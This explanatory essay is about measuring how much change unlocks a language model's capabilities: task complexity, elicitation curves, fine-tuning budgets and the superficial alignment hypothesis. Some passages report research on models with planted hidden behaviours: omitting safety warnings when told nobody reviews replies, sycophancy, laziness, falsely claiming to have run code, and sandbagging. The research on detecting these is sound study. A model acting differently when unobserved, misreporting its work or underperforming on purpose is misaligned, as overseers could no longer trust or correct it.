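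Some models can learn a great deal from context. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) tested a model that initially treated all 256 possible bytes as equally likely, which gives a loss of 8 bits per byte. After the model read a million bytes of Wikipedia in a single language, its loss was between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte for each of six languages, including English, Hindi and Korean. The losses aren't directly comparable across languages, partly because the text encoding uses one byte for a character in the Latin script, two in Arabic and three in Chinese. When the context contained numerals, the model also learned to count through carries, such as from 199 to 200, and to put three-digit numbers in order.

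The three worked examples that raised OLMo-2 1B's score on school mathematics contain far less than a million bytes, and they probably did more to show the model which task to do than to teach it the task. A written instruction can do some of this too. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) estimates how many demonstrations a task description is worth. For Qwen3.5 9B with one demonstration in the prompt, a relevant description was worth 6.5 demonstrations in one condition, while an irrelevant one was worth nothing. With 64 demonstrations, the irrelevant description was as harmful as removing about 50 of them.

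A description can replace several demonstrations, which suggests that demonstrations help partly by indicating what to do. But this doesn't show that the model already knew how to do the task, because a description can also state a rule that is new to the model.

Changing the answers in the examples is a more direct test. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". If a tester assigns these labels at random and the model still classifies new reviews correctly, the examples helped it locate the task without teaching it which reviews were positive. If the tester reverses every label and the model follows the reversal, it has learned something from the examples. It may have learned only one bit, which is whether the labels are the usual ones or reversed, and it still relied on an existing ability to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones.

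## Measuring the budget in examples, parameters, bits or cost

A tester who limits how much a model may change has to choose a unit for the limit, and different units can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. For example, a developer could try to improve the 7-billion-parameter assistant model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at mathematics in two ways. In a hypothetical fine-tuning run, the developer trains an ordinary rank-16 LoRA adapter on 100 worked solutions of 600 tokens each. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) reports a real experiment that used reinforcement learning to train an adapter with only 13 parameters. The model attempted each of 7,500 GSM8K problems four times in each of three passes, and a program checked its final answers.

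| Unit | Fine-tuning on worked solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 100 solutions | 7,500 problems with final answers |
| Tokens | 60,000 | About 27 million, at 300 per attempt |
| Compute | About 3 × 10¹⁵ operations | About 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations |
| Trained parameters | About 40 million | 13 |
| File size at 16 bits per parameter | 81 megabytes | 26 bytes |

The compute figures follow a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token the model generates. The fine-tuning run uses fewer examples, fewer tokens and less compute, but it trains about three million times as many parameters.

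### Examples, tokens and gradient steps

Examples are easy to count, and their number matters to anyone who has to write them. But one example can contain far more information than another. If a model considers the four options of a multiple-choice question equally likely, the correct label gives it 2 bits. A 600-token solution that averages 2 bits per token under the model's predictions gives it 1,200 bits. A budget of 100 examples could therefore allow 200 bits or 120,000.

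Large datasets also contain redundant information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained on MetaMath, which extends the GSM8K training problems to 395,000 examples, partly by rewording them. The dataset compresses to about 3 × 10⁷ bits, or only 76 bits per example.

Counting tokens accounts for the length of the examples but not for repetition. It is especially misleading in reinforcement learning, where the model writes the attempts it trains on. Morris and colleagues point out that these attempts contain no useful signal about the task until a grader scores them, and that a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit. Their 90,000 attempts therefore supplied at most 90,000 bits of feedback. Measured in bits, the 27 million tokens of reinforcement learning may have given the model less information than the 100 worked solutions would.

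The number of gradient steps depends on the batch size, and the learning rate determines how far each step moves the weights. Models trained for the same number of steps can also learn different amounts. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters on between 2,000 and 32,000 distinct mathematics examples while keeping the amount of training fixed. Adapters that had seen more distinct examples needed more bits to keep most of their improvement.

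### Trained parameters and prompt length

The number of trained parameters limits how much an adapter can store, but the limit is often too high to matter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained adapters on random token sequences and found that one on Qwen2.5-1.5B stored at least 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 40-million-parameter adapter in the table could hold 80 million bits, hundreds of times the information in its 100 solutions. Donoway and colleagues also consider it unclear how a network's parameter count relates to its effective complexity, which is one reason they measure code length.

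David and colleagues compressed each trained adapter, loaded it back into the original model, and looked for the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement on new examples. For mathematics, the Qwen2.5-7B adapter needed 0.41 bits per parameter, or about 2 megabytes instead of 81. The adapter for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has the same architecture but more training in mathematics, needed 1.03 bits per parameter, even though both adapters had the same number of parameters and the same training data. These figures don't show which model needed more bits to reach a given score, because each is based on 90% of that model's own improvement.

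Compressing an adapter can even improve its performance. David and colleagues deliberately trained an adapter on problems paired with worked solutions to other problems, which lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the same adapter raised accuracy to 82.9%. Much of the improvement came from reducing the magnitude of an update that was too large. A tester who tried only the full adapter would have concluded that the training had ruined the model's arithmetic.

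Prompt length in tokens is a natural measure of the budget when people can only prompt a model. But ten tokens of ordinary English may take 30 bits to specify, while ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 take 150. Token counts are almost meaningless for soft prompts, which consist of trained vectors instead of tokens from the vocabulary. In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, one such vector stored at 16 bits per number takes 65,536 bits, as much as about 4,400 random tokens.

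### Compute, money and expert labour

Measuring compute can account for work that the other units leave out, such as testing thousands of prompts or repeating a training run with different settings. It also allows prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to be compared in the same unit. On a chip that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the fine-tuning run in the table takes less than half a minute and the reinforcement learning takes about four and a half hours.

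That comparison leaves out the knowledge someone had to write into the 100 solutions and what earlier developers spent on the starting model. *Tina* (2025) used LoRA and reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason with few resources. But the starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned from the written reasoning of a much larger model. The cost of the final stage is therefore a poor guide to what it would take to get the same result from an ordinary pre-trained model.

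A budget in dollars covers both compute and labour. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour, an expert costs $100 an hour, and each worked solution takes half an hour to write. The fine-tuning run then costs $5,000, nearly all for the expert's time. The reinforcement learning costs less than $15, because GSM8K's problems and answers are already public. For a dangerous skill with no public answer key, someone might have to build a grader first, and that could cost more than everything else. A fixed dollar budget will also unlock more as computing gets cheaper.

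Expert labour is close to what an attacker without the relevant skills lacks, but it is hard to count. A month of a leading virologist's time isn't equivalent to a month of a student's, and another model may do the work instead. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed training examples for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. They had Olmo 3 32B Thinking write ten answers to each of 15,000 prompts, then kept the distinct answers that passed an automatic check, which left 37,000 examples. Nobody wrote these answers by hand, so a budget in hours of human work would count almost nothing for them. But they contained some of what the larger model had learned, and its developers had trained it on the same prompts.

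### The superficial alignment hypothesis and its critics

In a 2023 paper, Zhou and colleagues trained a model to follow instructions using 1,000 examples and proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it which formats to use with people. They reasoned that, if so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

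Supporters have since offered three kinds of evidence: fine-tuning works with few examples, it works when only a few parameters change, and a careful prompt sometimes works without training. All three are meant to show that the change is small, but they use different units of size, so nobody could say whether they supported the same conclusion.

Critics have mostly attacked the prediction about small datasets. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx found that scores on tests of skills such as mathematics and coding kept rising with more fine-tuning examples, following a power law. If a few examples were enough to bring out everything the model knew, scores should have levelled off early. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, an online essay, finds the hypothesis vague and argues against the prediction instead. It counts the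 thin 2023 results, which included no benchmark tests, as evidence against the prediction, although missing tests are a better reason to call it unproven than false.

In another objection, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can show after retraining only its output layer, the last step that turns internal activity into token probabilities. Retraining that layer wasn't enough for good performance on GSM8K, so they concluded that learning to reason is more than superficial.

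Vergara-Browne and colleagues think both sides ignored the target level of performance. A model may need very little help to reach 70% and a great deal to reach 90%, which would be consistent with both the early successes and the power law. They also see no reason to consider only changes to the output layer, a method that needed long descriptions and still scored poorly when they measured it on Olmo 3 7B.

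### Task complexity

Their proposed common unit is the length in bits of a computer program. A task T consists of a set of inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring the outputs. A program's score is its average over those inputs. The task complexity at target level δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

C(T_δ) = the smallest length(P) among programs P with score(P) ≥ δ.

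If the program can also read a model's weights, θ, without adding to its own length, the result is the conditional task complexity:

C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest length(P) among programs P with score(P, using θ) ≥ δ.

For example, a program written from scratch to solve 90% of school mathematics problems must interpret English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. If a good language model is available, a program may need only a prompt and a few lines of code to run the model.

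A model with parameters θ is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task T if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning that some program of length at most b can reach performance δ on the task when given the model. This is the budgeted definition of a capability, where the budget limits the program's length and any program is allowed. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex without a model, but a pre-trained model is (b, δ)-adaptable to them for some fairly small b and fairly high δ.

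Vergara-Browne and colleagues built their programs in three ways:

- Prompt programs contain a few compressed examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task. The program decompresses them and puts them before each question.
- Data programs contain compressed training examples and the code to fine-tune the model on them. They used between 8 and 32,768 examples, or the full dataset.
- Adapter programs contain the weights of an adapter that the researchers have already trained. Each weight usually takes 16 bits, although one method learned to use fewer.

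The compression uses the model's own predictions, so text that the model expects takes very few bits. Alice used the same code to send her labels to Bob. With this code, one long, surprising demonstration takes more bits than many predictable ones. Counting examples or tokens would not capture this difference. For Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, prompt programs gave the best scores at the shortest lengths, data programs at intermediate lengths and adapters at the longest.

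### How the budget decides whether a model reaches 75%

For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a program of 4,358 bits scored 72.2% on GSM8K, and one of about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, scored 78.4%. If the target is 75%, these results show that the model has the capability with a budget of 151 kilobytes, but not whether it has it with a budget of 4,358 bits. The smaller budget would be enough for a target of 70%. Neither program reached 80%, and much larger ones did little better than 78.4%.

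Even the 4,358 bits overstate how much information about mathematics the program contained. The script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits, so if this was a prompt program, as the shortest ones usually were, the compressed prompt took only 654 bits, or 82 bytes. A program that runs the model with an empty prompt takes 2,952 bits, so the improvement over the unprompted model required only about 1,400 more bits.

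These lengths depend on the programming language. In theory, switching languages changes the complexity of every task by no more than some fixed number of bits. That number could be in the thousands, which hardly matters for a program of several megabytes but is much more than the length of a 654-bit prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used Python and didn't count the code in its libraries. They note that someone could cheat by hiding the whole program in a library, which they avoided doing.

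Each result is only an upper bound, so another program of 4,358 bits might reach 75%. No general procedure can compute task complexity exactly, so testers can't remove this uncertainty by searching harder. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to find shorter programs by combining training examples with a few adjustable weights, but the combination didn't beat their existing results. They say it is unclear whether those results were close to the best possible.

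Some of the bounds are probably very loose. The pre-trained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only at about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, enough to store a complete replacement for its weights. But the replacement weights came from fine-tuning on a dataset that compresses to 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program more than 1,600 times shorter could recreate them by containing the dataset and the exact training procedure.

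Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a similar argument about work by Liu and colleagues (2024), who compressed the changes from fine-tuning to about one bit per model parameter. For SmolLM3, that would be 3 × 10⁹ bits, a hundred times the size of the dataset. The size of the stored change may therefore reflect how the researchers stored it more than how much information the task requires. However, the data programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues built still scored below the full fine-tune of SmolLM3, perhaps because they tried a different range of learning rates.

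### Shorter programs after post-training

Post-training greatly shortened the programs. The pre-trained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score and one of about 3 megabytes for IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, scored little better. The best scores also improved, with SmolLM3's rising from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

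Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret the shorter programs as evidence that post-training makes what a model learned in pre-training easier to access. However, programs also get shorter if post-training teaches the model something new, because the program no longer has to supply information that the weights now contain. This is a real possibility here, since they acknowledge that the post-training data for both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval.

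A fairer test would use tasks that the post-training data didn't cover. They also plotted lengths and scores for English-to-French translation and for e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. But they show these results only in graphs, without stating the scores, and they base their conclusions about post-training on the two tasks that the post-training data covered.

### The cost of finding a short program

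The main objection to task complexity is that it leaves out how much work it took to find the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the final program. If they train an adapter on 395,000 examples, they count the adapter but not the examples or the discarded runs with other settings.

The 13-number adapter, an extreme case, fits into 26 bytes, but each training run produced 90,000 attempts at problems. Morris and colleagues compared seven learning rates with three runs each, or about 1.9 million attempts for one adapter size. The 26 bytes also exclude the code that expands the 13 numbers into changes throughout the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' scripts took between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, so the shortest is ten times as long as the 208-bit adapter.

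The size of the model's gain is also uncertain. Morris and colleagues report that accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%, but a table in the same paper lists 88.2% for the model before fine-tuning and 76.0% for a smaller model. If 88.2% is the correct baseline, most of the reported improvement disappears.

The adapter's length limits how much of the skill it can supply. However long the search took, 208 bits are too few to teach a model arithmetic from scratch, so nearly all of the skill must come from the original model.

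When a task depends on a single secret that is hard to find, a short program is weaker evidence that the model already had the capability. If the task is to read one encrypted file, for example, a 128-bit key is short but supplies exactly what the model lacked.

Length also doesn't measure the compute needed to run the program. A program that contains fine-tuning data has to train the model before it can answer anything, while one that contains an adapter is longer but works almost immediately. A tester could also write a program that contains problems and final answers and runs reinforcement learning on them itself. That would avoid the earlier search but make the program very slow.

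Reporting both the length of the program and the resources used to find it would make a safety test more useful. Neither measurement is likely to carry over reliably from school mathematics to other skills. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, examined several surprising claims about reinforcement learning and found that many held only when the model was already well suited to the task. On harder combinations of model and task, the techniques behind these claims taught the model little, although standard reinforcement learning still worked. Morris and colleagues also restrict their conclusions to mathematics.

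### Why there is no single correct budget

Vergara-Browne and colleagues leave b and δ open because they have no principled way to choose them. The shortest program that reaches a target never gets shorter as the target rises, but the definition doesn't specify a length at which a model stops using capabilities it already has and starts learning new ones. Developers and lawmakers who need a yes-or-no answer have to set a threshold for their own purposes.

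The superficial alignment hypothesis is difficult to refute when the budget and the required score are left unspecified. A supporter can cite a score of 72.2% reached with half a kilobyte, while a critic can insist on 90%. They could accept all the same measurements and still disagree about whether the hypothesis is true.

The definitions do suggest a more direct measure of what a model contributes. The information that a model contains about a task would be

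I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ),

or the number of bits that having the model saves. If solving a task took 10 million bits without a model and 4,000 with it, the model would contain 9,996,000 bits of information about the task.

Nobody can measure this information yet for school mathematics, because calculating C(T_δ) requires finding the shortest program that solves the problems without a pre-trained model. One possible program includes the whole model, so the information can't be much more than the model's compressed size, which is nearly 5 gigabytes for SmolLM3. The real figure could be far lower. Subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't measure it either. If the best programs found are 10 million bits long without the model and 4,000 bits long with it, shorter undiscovered programs could make the true difference anything from zero to 10 million bits.

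Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that this quantity could help judge the safety of releasing a model's weights. If a model contains little information about a dangerous task, releasing it doesn't make the task much easier. But attackers already have other open models, so a new one could contain a lot of information about hacking and still add almost nothing to what they can do. It would be more relevant to compare the lengths of the shortest programs that use only existing public models and the shortest that can also use the new one. Testers could estimate both with the same search methods and effort, although the difference would show only how much the new model helped their own search.

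## How performance rises with more fine-tuning

Whether a model can reach a target score often depends on the exact budget, so a tester learns more by measuring its score at many budgets than at one. Plotting the scores against the budget gives an elicitation curve. Most published curves measure the budget in training examples or trained parameters, but any unit would work.

### Making an elicitation curve

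Suppose a tester wants to measure a model after training on 50, 500 and 5,000 examples. Each run has to start from the original model, and the training sets should be nested, meaning that the 500 examples include the 50 and the 5,000 include the 500. If the three sets were unrelated, the score might rise only because a larger set happened to contain better examples.

The training settings have to suit the size of the training set. With batches of ten, one pass through 50 examples takes five gradient steps, while one pass through 5,000 takes 500. A tester who always makes a single pass could conclude that an ability needs thousands of examples when it only needed more steps. Tuning the learning rate and the number of passes separately for each size is safer, using questions that appear in neither the training data nor the final test.

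The format of the examples can also matter. The online post *thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation* describes a model that predicts chess moves, for which the examples can present the game in standard notation or as a conversation between user and assistant, who take turns. The post warns that many independent users might stumble on a format that works much better than the one the evaluators chose. A performance curve made with one format may therefore be too low at every point.

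Small training sets give erratic results, so each point on the curve needs several runs with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices, such as the order of the examples). *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tested ways to recover abilities that models have but don't show. In one comparison, five full fine-tuning runs with four examples averaged 68.05, with a spread of ±9.43. With sixteen examples, the average was 67.90 and the spread ±3.34. A curve of the averages would be nearly flat, even though the extra examples made a bad run much less likely.

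Under the budgeted definition, a model has a capability if even one change within the budget unlocks it. Testers should therefore retest the best run on new questions and report that result along with the average.

A curve also needs a ceiling, which is an estimate of the best score the model could reach. Testers often use the score after full fine-tuning on all the available data. They can then calculate the share of the performance gap that a smaller change recovers:

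share recovered = (score after the change − original score) / (ceiling − original score)

If a model scores 20% before fine-tuning, 65% after fine-tuning on 50 examples and 80% after full fine-tuning, the 50 examples recover 45 of the 60 points between the first and last scores, or 75% of the gap. If the same 50 examples raise a control model from 20% to 26%, they recover only 10% of the same gap, so most of the original model's gain depended on something the control lacked.

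The share can mislead when the gap is small. For a model that starts at 75% with a ceiling of 80%, a two-point error in the score changes the share by 40 percentage points. The share also depends on the ceiling. If full fine-tuning had gone badly in the first case and reached only 70%, the same 50 examples would appear to recover 90% of the gap.

### Training only a few parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, measured how much of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and the fully fine-tuned one is closed by training different numbers of parameters. The experimenters chose the parameters at random and left the rest unchanged. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, while closing 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. These parameter counts are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters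 might do the same with fewer.

An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the results across several types of task and across model families and sizes. The table shows an illustrative logistic curve that passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000. It is not fitted to any one model in the study.

| Trained parameters | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 81% |
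| 10,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 99% |

At about two bits per parameter, 100 parameters can store about 200 bits, so most of a large gain at this size must come from the original model, as with the 13-number adapter. 10,000 parameters can store about 20,000 bits, enough to teach the model a good deal, so the last part of the gap may include some teaching even if the first half was elicitation. Full fine-tuning, which sets the ceiling, can also teach the model, and anything it teaches is included in the gap.

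*Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) also adapted models by training a small random selection of their weights, and its results suggest that LoRA doesn't depend on its particular structure to be effective. On this view, LoRA works because it limits how much training can change, which helps when there is little data, and other limits might work about as well.

Small adapters can also bring out long worked reasoning. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter, in which each matrix is a single row or column of numbers, for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. They found it could elicit most of the capabilities that distinguish reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer.

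### Comparing the curve with a control

A parameter curve is more informative when a tester can compare it with the curve of a similar model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for behaviours instead of capabilities. The models could all produce the behaviours being studied, such as leaving out a safety warning, and the test was whether a model had a hidden tendency towards one.

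Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to leave out warnings only when it was told in its instructions that nobody would review its replies. A control version always gave the warnings. They made four more pairs of models with other behaviours, such as agreeing with a user's faulty reasoning. Using ten prompting and prefilling attacks, with 100 replies from each model per attack, they could not distinguish the hidden-behaviour models from their controls.

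Kane and colleagues then trained both models in each pair on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, without the instructions that triggered it. After they updated only 5% of the parameters, all five models with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than their controls. For most of the behaviours, the difference was largest when training changed between 3% and 10% of the parameters. Neither model learned the behaviour when training changed far fewer parameters, and both learned it when training changed too many.

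The same test separated behaviours within one model. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained 5% of an adapter's parameters on examples of each. The false claims reached 64% of their level after training the whole adapter, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. (This measure divides one score by the other without subtracting the score before training, so it isn't a share of the gap. A model that already showed a behaviour half as often as after full training would start at 50%.)

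The method depends on choosing the right fraction. One of the five hidden behaviours was laziness, in which the model completes only part of a list of tasks. At 5%, even the model with hidden laziness struggled to learn to be lazy from the examples, and the difference from its control was largest between 10% and 50%. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or detects one that isn't there. They also tested behaviours that the models could produce from the start, so the results may not apply to skills that a model could lack entirely.

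### Training on more examples

The best-known evidence on how many examples fine-tuning needs is a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues, whose model, LIMA, learned to follow instructions from 1,000 examples. In 2025, two projects, s1 and LIMO, extended the approach to mathematical reasoning, each fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 or fewer worked solutions. Neither project established how few examples were enough, or whether smaller models would respond the same way.

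*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found that training the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct on only 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions gained little or got worse.

The smaller models received the same kind of examples, but their scores improved little or not at all, so 29 solutions were not enough to teach reasoning to every model that could read them. A loss curve would still have shown progress, because their loss on new worked solutions fell as they learned something about how such solutions look, even though they got no better at reaching the right answers.

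However, the 32-billion-parameter model may simply learn faster. The study found that a rank-1 adapter, with 0.03% as many trainable parameters, substantially improved it, so the larger model probably didn't do better only because training could change more of its weights. It could still have learned faster, because the frozen weights also affect how much a model learns from each example.

### How much tasks differ

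In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks in areas such as law, medicine and finance. For each task, they used seven amounts of data, from 50 examples to 5,000. Accuracy jumped with the first 50 examples on some tasks, while on others it hardly changed at first and then rose sharply. On most tasks, accuracy levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples.

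Accuracy before training didn't reliably predict which pattern a task would follow. Tasks with similar starting scores could need very different amounts of data, so a tester can't tell from a low score on the unmodified model whether training on 50 examples would raise it.

Je and Raffel set the original score to 0 and the ceiling to 1, so their curves show the share of the gap recovered. The ceiling was human performance or the model's best score, whichever was higher. If a model did worse with more data, they kept its earlier, better score. This suits the budgeted definition, because a tester with a budget of 500 examples can use only 200.

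They summarised each curve by the area under it, with the number of examples on a logarithmic scale. An area near 1 means that the model improved almost at once, and an area near 0 means that it improved only at the end. They then approximated the whole curve by

share recovered = xᵖ, where p = (1 − area) / area

and x is the position along the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1. If the scale runs from one example to 5,000, a task with an area of 0.8 reaches 80% of the gap after about 33 examples. With an area of 0.5 it takes about 910, and with an area of 0.2 about 3,150.

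Je and Raffel also estimated the area from 32 labelled examples without fine-tuning the model. For each example, they calculated the gradient, which gives the direction in which training would move the weights. They then measured how similar these directions were across the examples on which the model had low confidence. Tasks with more similar directions tended to need less data. The estimated area was off by 0.086 on average. For a task with a true area of 0.5, an error of that size would change the predicted requirement from 910 examples to about 500 or 1,440.

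One explanation is that when every example pushes the weights in the same direction, a single small change helps with all of them. We would expect this if fine-tuning only had to bring out an existing skill. But the examples could also push in the same direction because they all teach the same answer format. Je and Raffel wanted to reduce the cost of labelling data and didn't use control models, so their curves don't show which explanation is right.

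They selected 30 tasks on which the model could get close to the ceiling, and most involved choosing a category or answering a question. But on two broad collections of exam questions, MMLU and MedMCQA, the model was still below about 75% of human performance after 10,000 examples. MMLU covers 57 subjects and MedMCQA about 2,400 healthcare topics, so an example about one topic may not help much with the others.

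### Slow improvement without a plateau

Under a power law like the one Raghavendra and colleagues found, each tenfold increase in fine-tuning data reduces errors by the same proportion. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions wrong after 100 examples, and every tenfold increase cuts its errors by 29%. It would get about 43% wrong after 1,000 examples, 30% after 10,000 and 21% after 100,000.

This curve looks like a quick gain followed by a plateau on linear axes, because the first 900 extra examples remove about 17 points of error and the next 9,000 remove only 12. It is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with no point that marks where elicitation ends and teaching begins. The same measurements could therefore illustrate either the claim that a few examples are enough or the claim that more data always helps.

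### Effective data transferred

Another way to interpret a fine-tuning curve is to compare it with the curve for a model of the same size that starts from random weights. Hernandez and colleagues proposed a measure based on this comparison in 2021, called effective data transferred:

D_T = D_E − D_F

Here, D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, and D_E is the amount of the same kind of data that the untrained model would need to reach the same loss. If a pre-trained model reaches a certain loss after 1 million tokens of computer code and an untrained one needs 50 million, pre-training was worth 49 million tokens of code. When fine-tuning data was scarce, they found that a power law described the amount transferred:

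D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β,

where N is the number of parameters and k, α and β are constants that depend on the kinds of data. Larger models transfer more, so with the same fine-tuning data they behave as if they had seen more of the new material.

The amount transferred from pre-training can be close to zero when there is a lot of fine-tuning data. This was the case for Codex, where pre-training sped up fine-tuning but did not noticeably improve final performance.

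Effective data transferred measures how much pre-training helped a model learn a skill, not whether the model already had the skill. A model that knows English and arithmetic has a large advantage over a randomly initialized network in learning to program, even if it has never seen code.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and it appears abruptly in larger ones. Developers would like to know in advance how large a model must be to acquire a dangerous ability. Snell and colleagues proposed fine-tuning small models to find out. A small model that fails a task when prompted may begin to succeed after fine-tuning, so the tester can measure a trend and extrapolate to the size at which a model would succeed without fine-tuning.

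The extrapolation assumes that fine-tuning a small model predicts what prompting will elicit from a large one. Fine-tuning could overstate this by teaching the small model a narrow version of the skill that prompting never elicits. It could also understate it, because fine-tuning might not help at all below some model size, as when 29 worked solutions did little for the smaller Qwen models.

Other methods use existing test scores and don't need fine-tuning. *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) found that several emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that could be predicted from small models. It also found that scores on simpler tests predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the accuracy that current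 post-training methods can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They used about 7,000 performance results to fit an S-shaped curve near the top of the range of scores at each amount of compute. Because the curve follows the best results instead of the average, it is closer to measuring capability under the budgeted definition. However, it describes what developers have achieved so far, and better methods could raise it.

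Random variation between training runs makes these predictions harder. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models of the same size with different random seeds and found that on some tasks the models split into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. The chance of success rises gradually with model size, but a developer who trains only one model at each size may see a sudden jump. Averaging the runs can also mislead, because if half score 90% and half score 10%, the average is 50%, which no model scored.

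A similar split can occur during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds at each size. Abilities appeared suddenly and at unpredictable times, when a model learned attention patterns that the task depended on. If so, a model may gain an ability within a small part of its training, and it can make sense to ask whether it had the ability at a given point.

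### Abilities that prompts reveal late

Even when an ability appears suddenly, how soon testers notice it depends on which changes they try. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* with small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained the models on 2,048 images each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then tested whether the models could draw small blue circles, which they had never seen. To succeed, a model had to combine the colour of one group with the size of another.

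At first, when a model received the input for a small blue circle, it drew something close to a kind it had trained on, such as a large blue circle. Later, its drawings abruptly began to shift towards the correct combination. The abilities developed faster when the differences were easier to see. For example, the model learned colour sooner when the contrast between red and blue was stronger.

Park and colleagues found that the change of course coincided with the point at which a hidden ability emerged. By altering the model's internal activity, they could make it draw small blue circles earlier in training than the ordinary input could. The model therefore acquired the ability to change colour or size independently before it learned to use that ability in response to ordinary input, so a test using only ordinary inputs would have dated the ability too late.

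The intervention probably didn't supply the ability by itself, because then it should have worked from the beginning of training. But the images were tiny and had only a few properties, and the testers knew exactly which ones to alter. Nobody has that advantage when testing a large language model for a dangerous skill. Park and colleagues hypothesize that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities in this way.

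### Reading the shape of a curve

If a capability is latent, performance should jump early in fine-tuning, as it often does in password-locked models. Learning an answer format or a simple rule can also cause an early jump, so the tester needs a control model that can already use the format and learn simple rules. If the control improves just as quickly, the jump is weak evidence that the original model already had the capability.

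A slow rise in performance usually suggests that fine-tuning is teaching the model something new. But like a high EDL, it can also come from an inefficient training method. If a test mixes familiar and unfamiliar topics, the curve may rise quickly at first and then slowly, so each topic needs its own curve.

Late thresholds are the hardest to interpret. Some are caused by the way testers score long tasks. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model must get every step right to reach the correct answer. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves about 0.1% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Steady improvement on individual steps then looks like a long period of no progress followed by a breakthrough, unless testers measure the steps separately. Scoring can't explain every threshold, however. Zhao and colleagues still found a split between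 successful and unsuccessful runs when they measured the loss, which changes continuously.

A threshold may also appear because the tester tried too few runs to find one that works. If a fine-tuning run with 50 examples succeeds one time in twenty, five runs will all fail about 77% of the time. The tester would then report that 50 examples aren't enough, though someone who kept trying would eventually find a run in which they were.

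None of this gives an elicitation curve a natural cut-off. The steepest point of a logistic curve can't serve as one, because its position depends on the scale of the axis. The curve for the table of trained parameters is steepest at 100 on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis it is steepest at the very beginning and flattens from there.

Comparing the original model's curve with the control's gives a better basis for a limit. A tester can look for the range of budgets in which the original model reaches the target level and the control doesn't, as Kane and colleagues did with fractions of the parameters. The range will depend on the skill and the control. If both models reach the target at nearly the same budget, the curves give no reason to think that the original had the capability and the control lacked it.

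## Whether reinforcement learning unlocks reasoning or adds it

With reinforcement learning, it is hard to tell whether training elicits an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one, because the model trains on its own attempts instead of worked solutions, yet often becomes much better at mathematics and programming.

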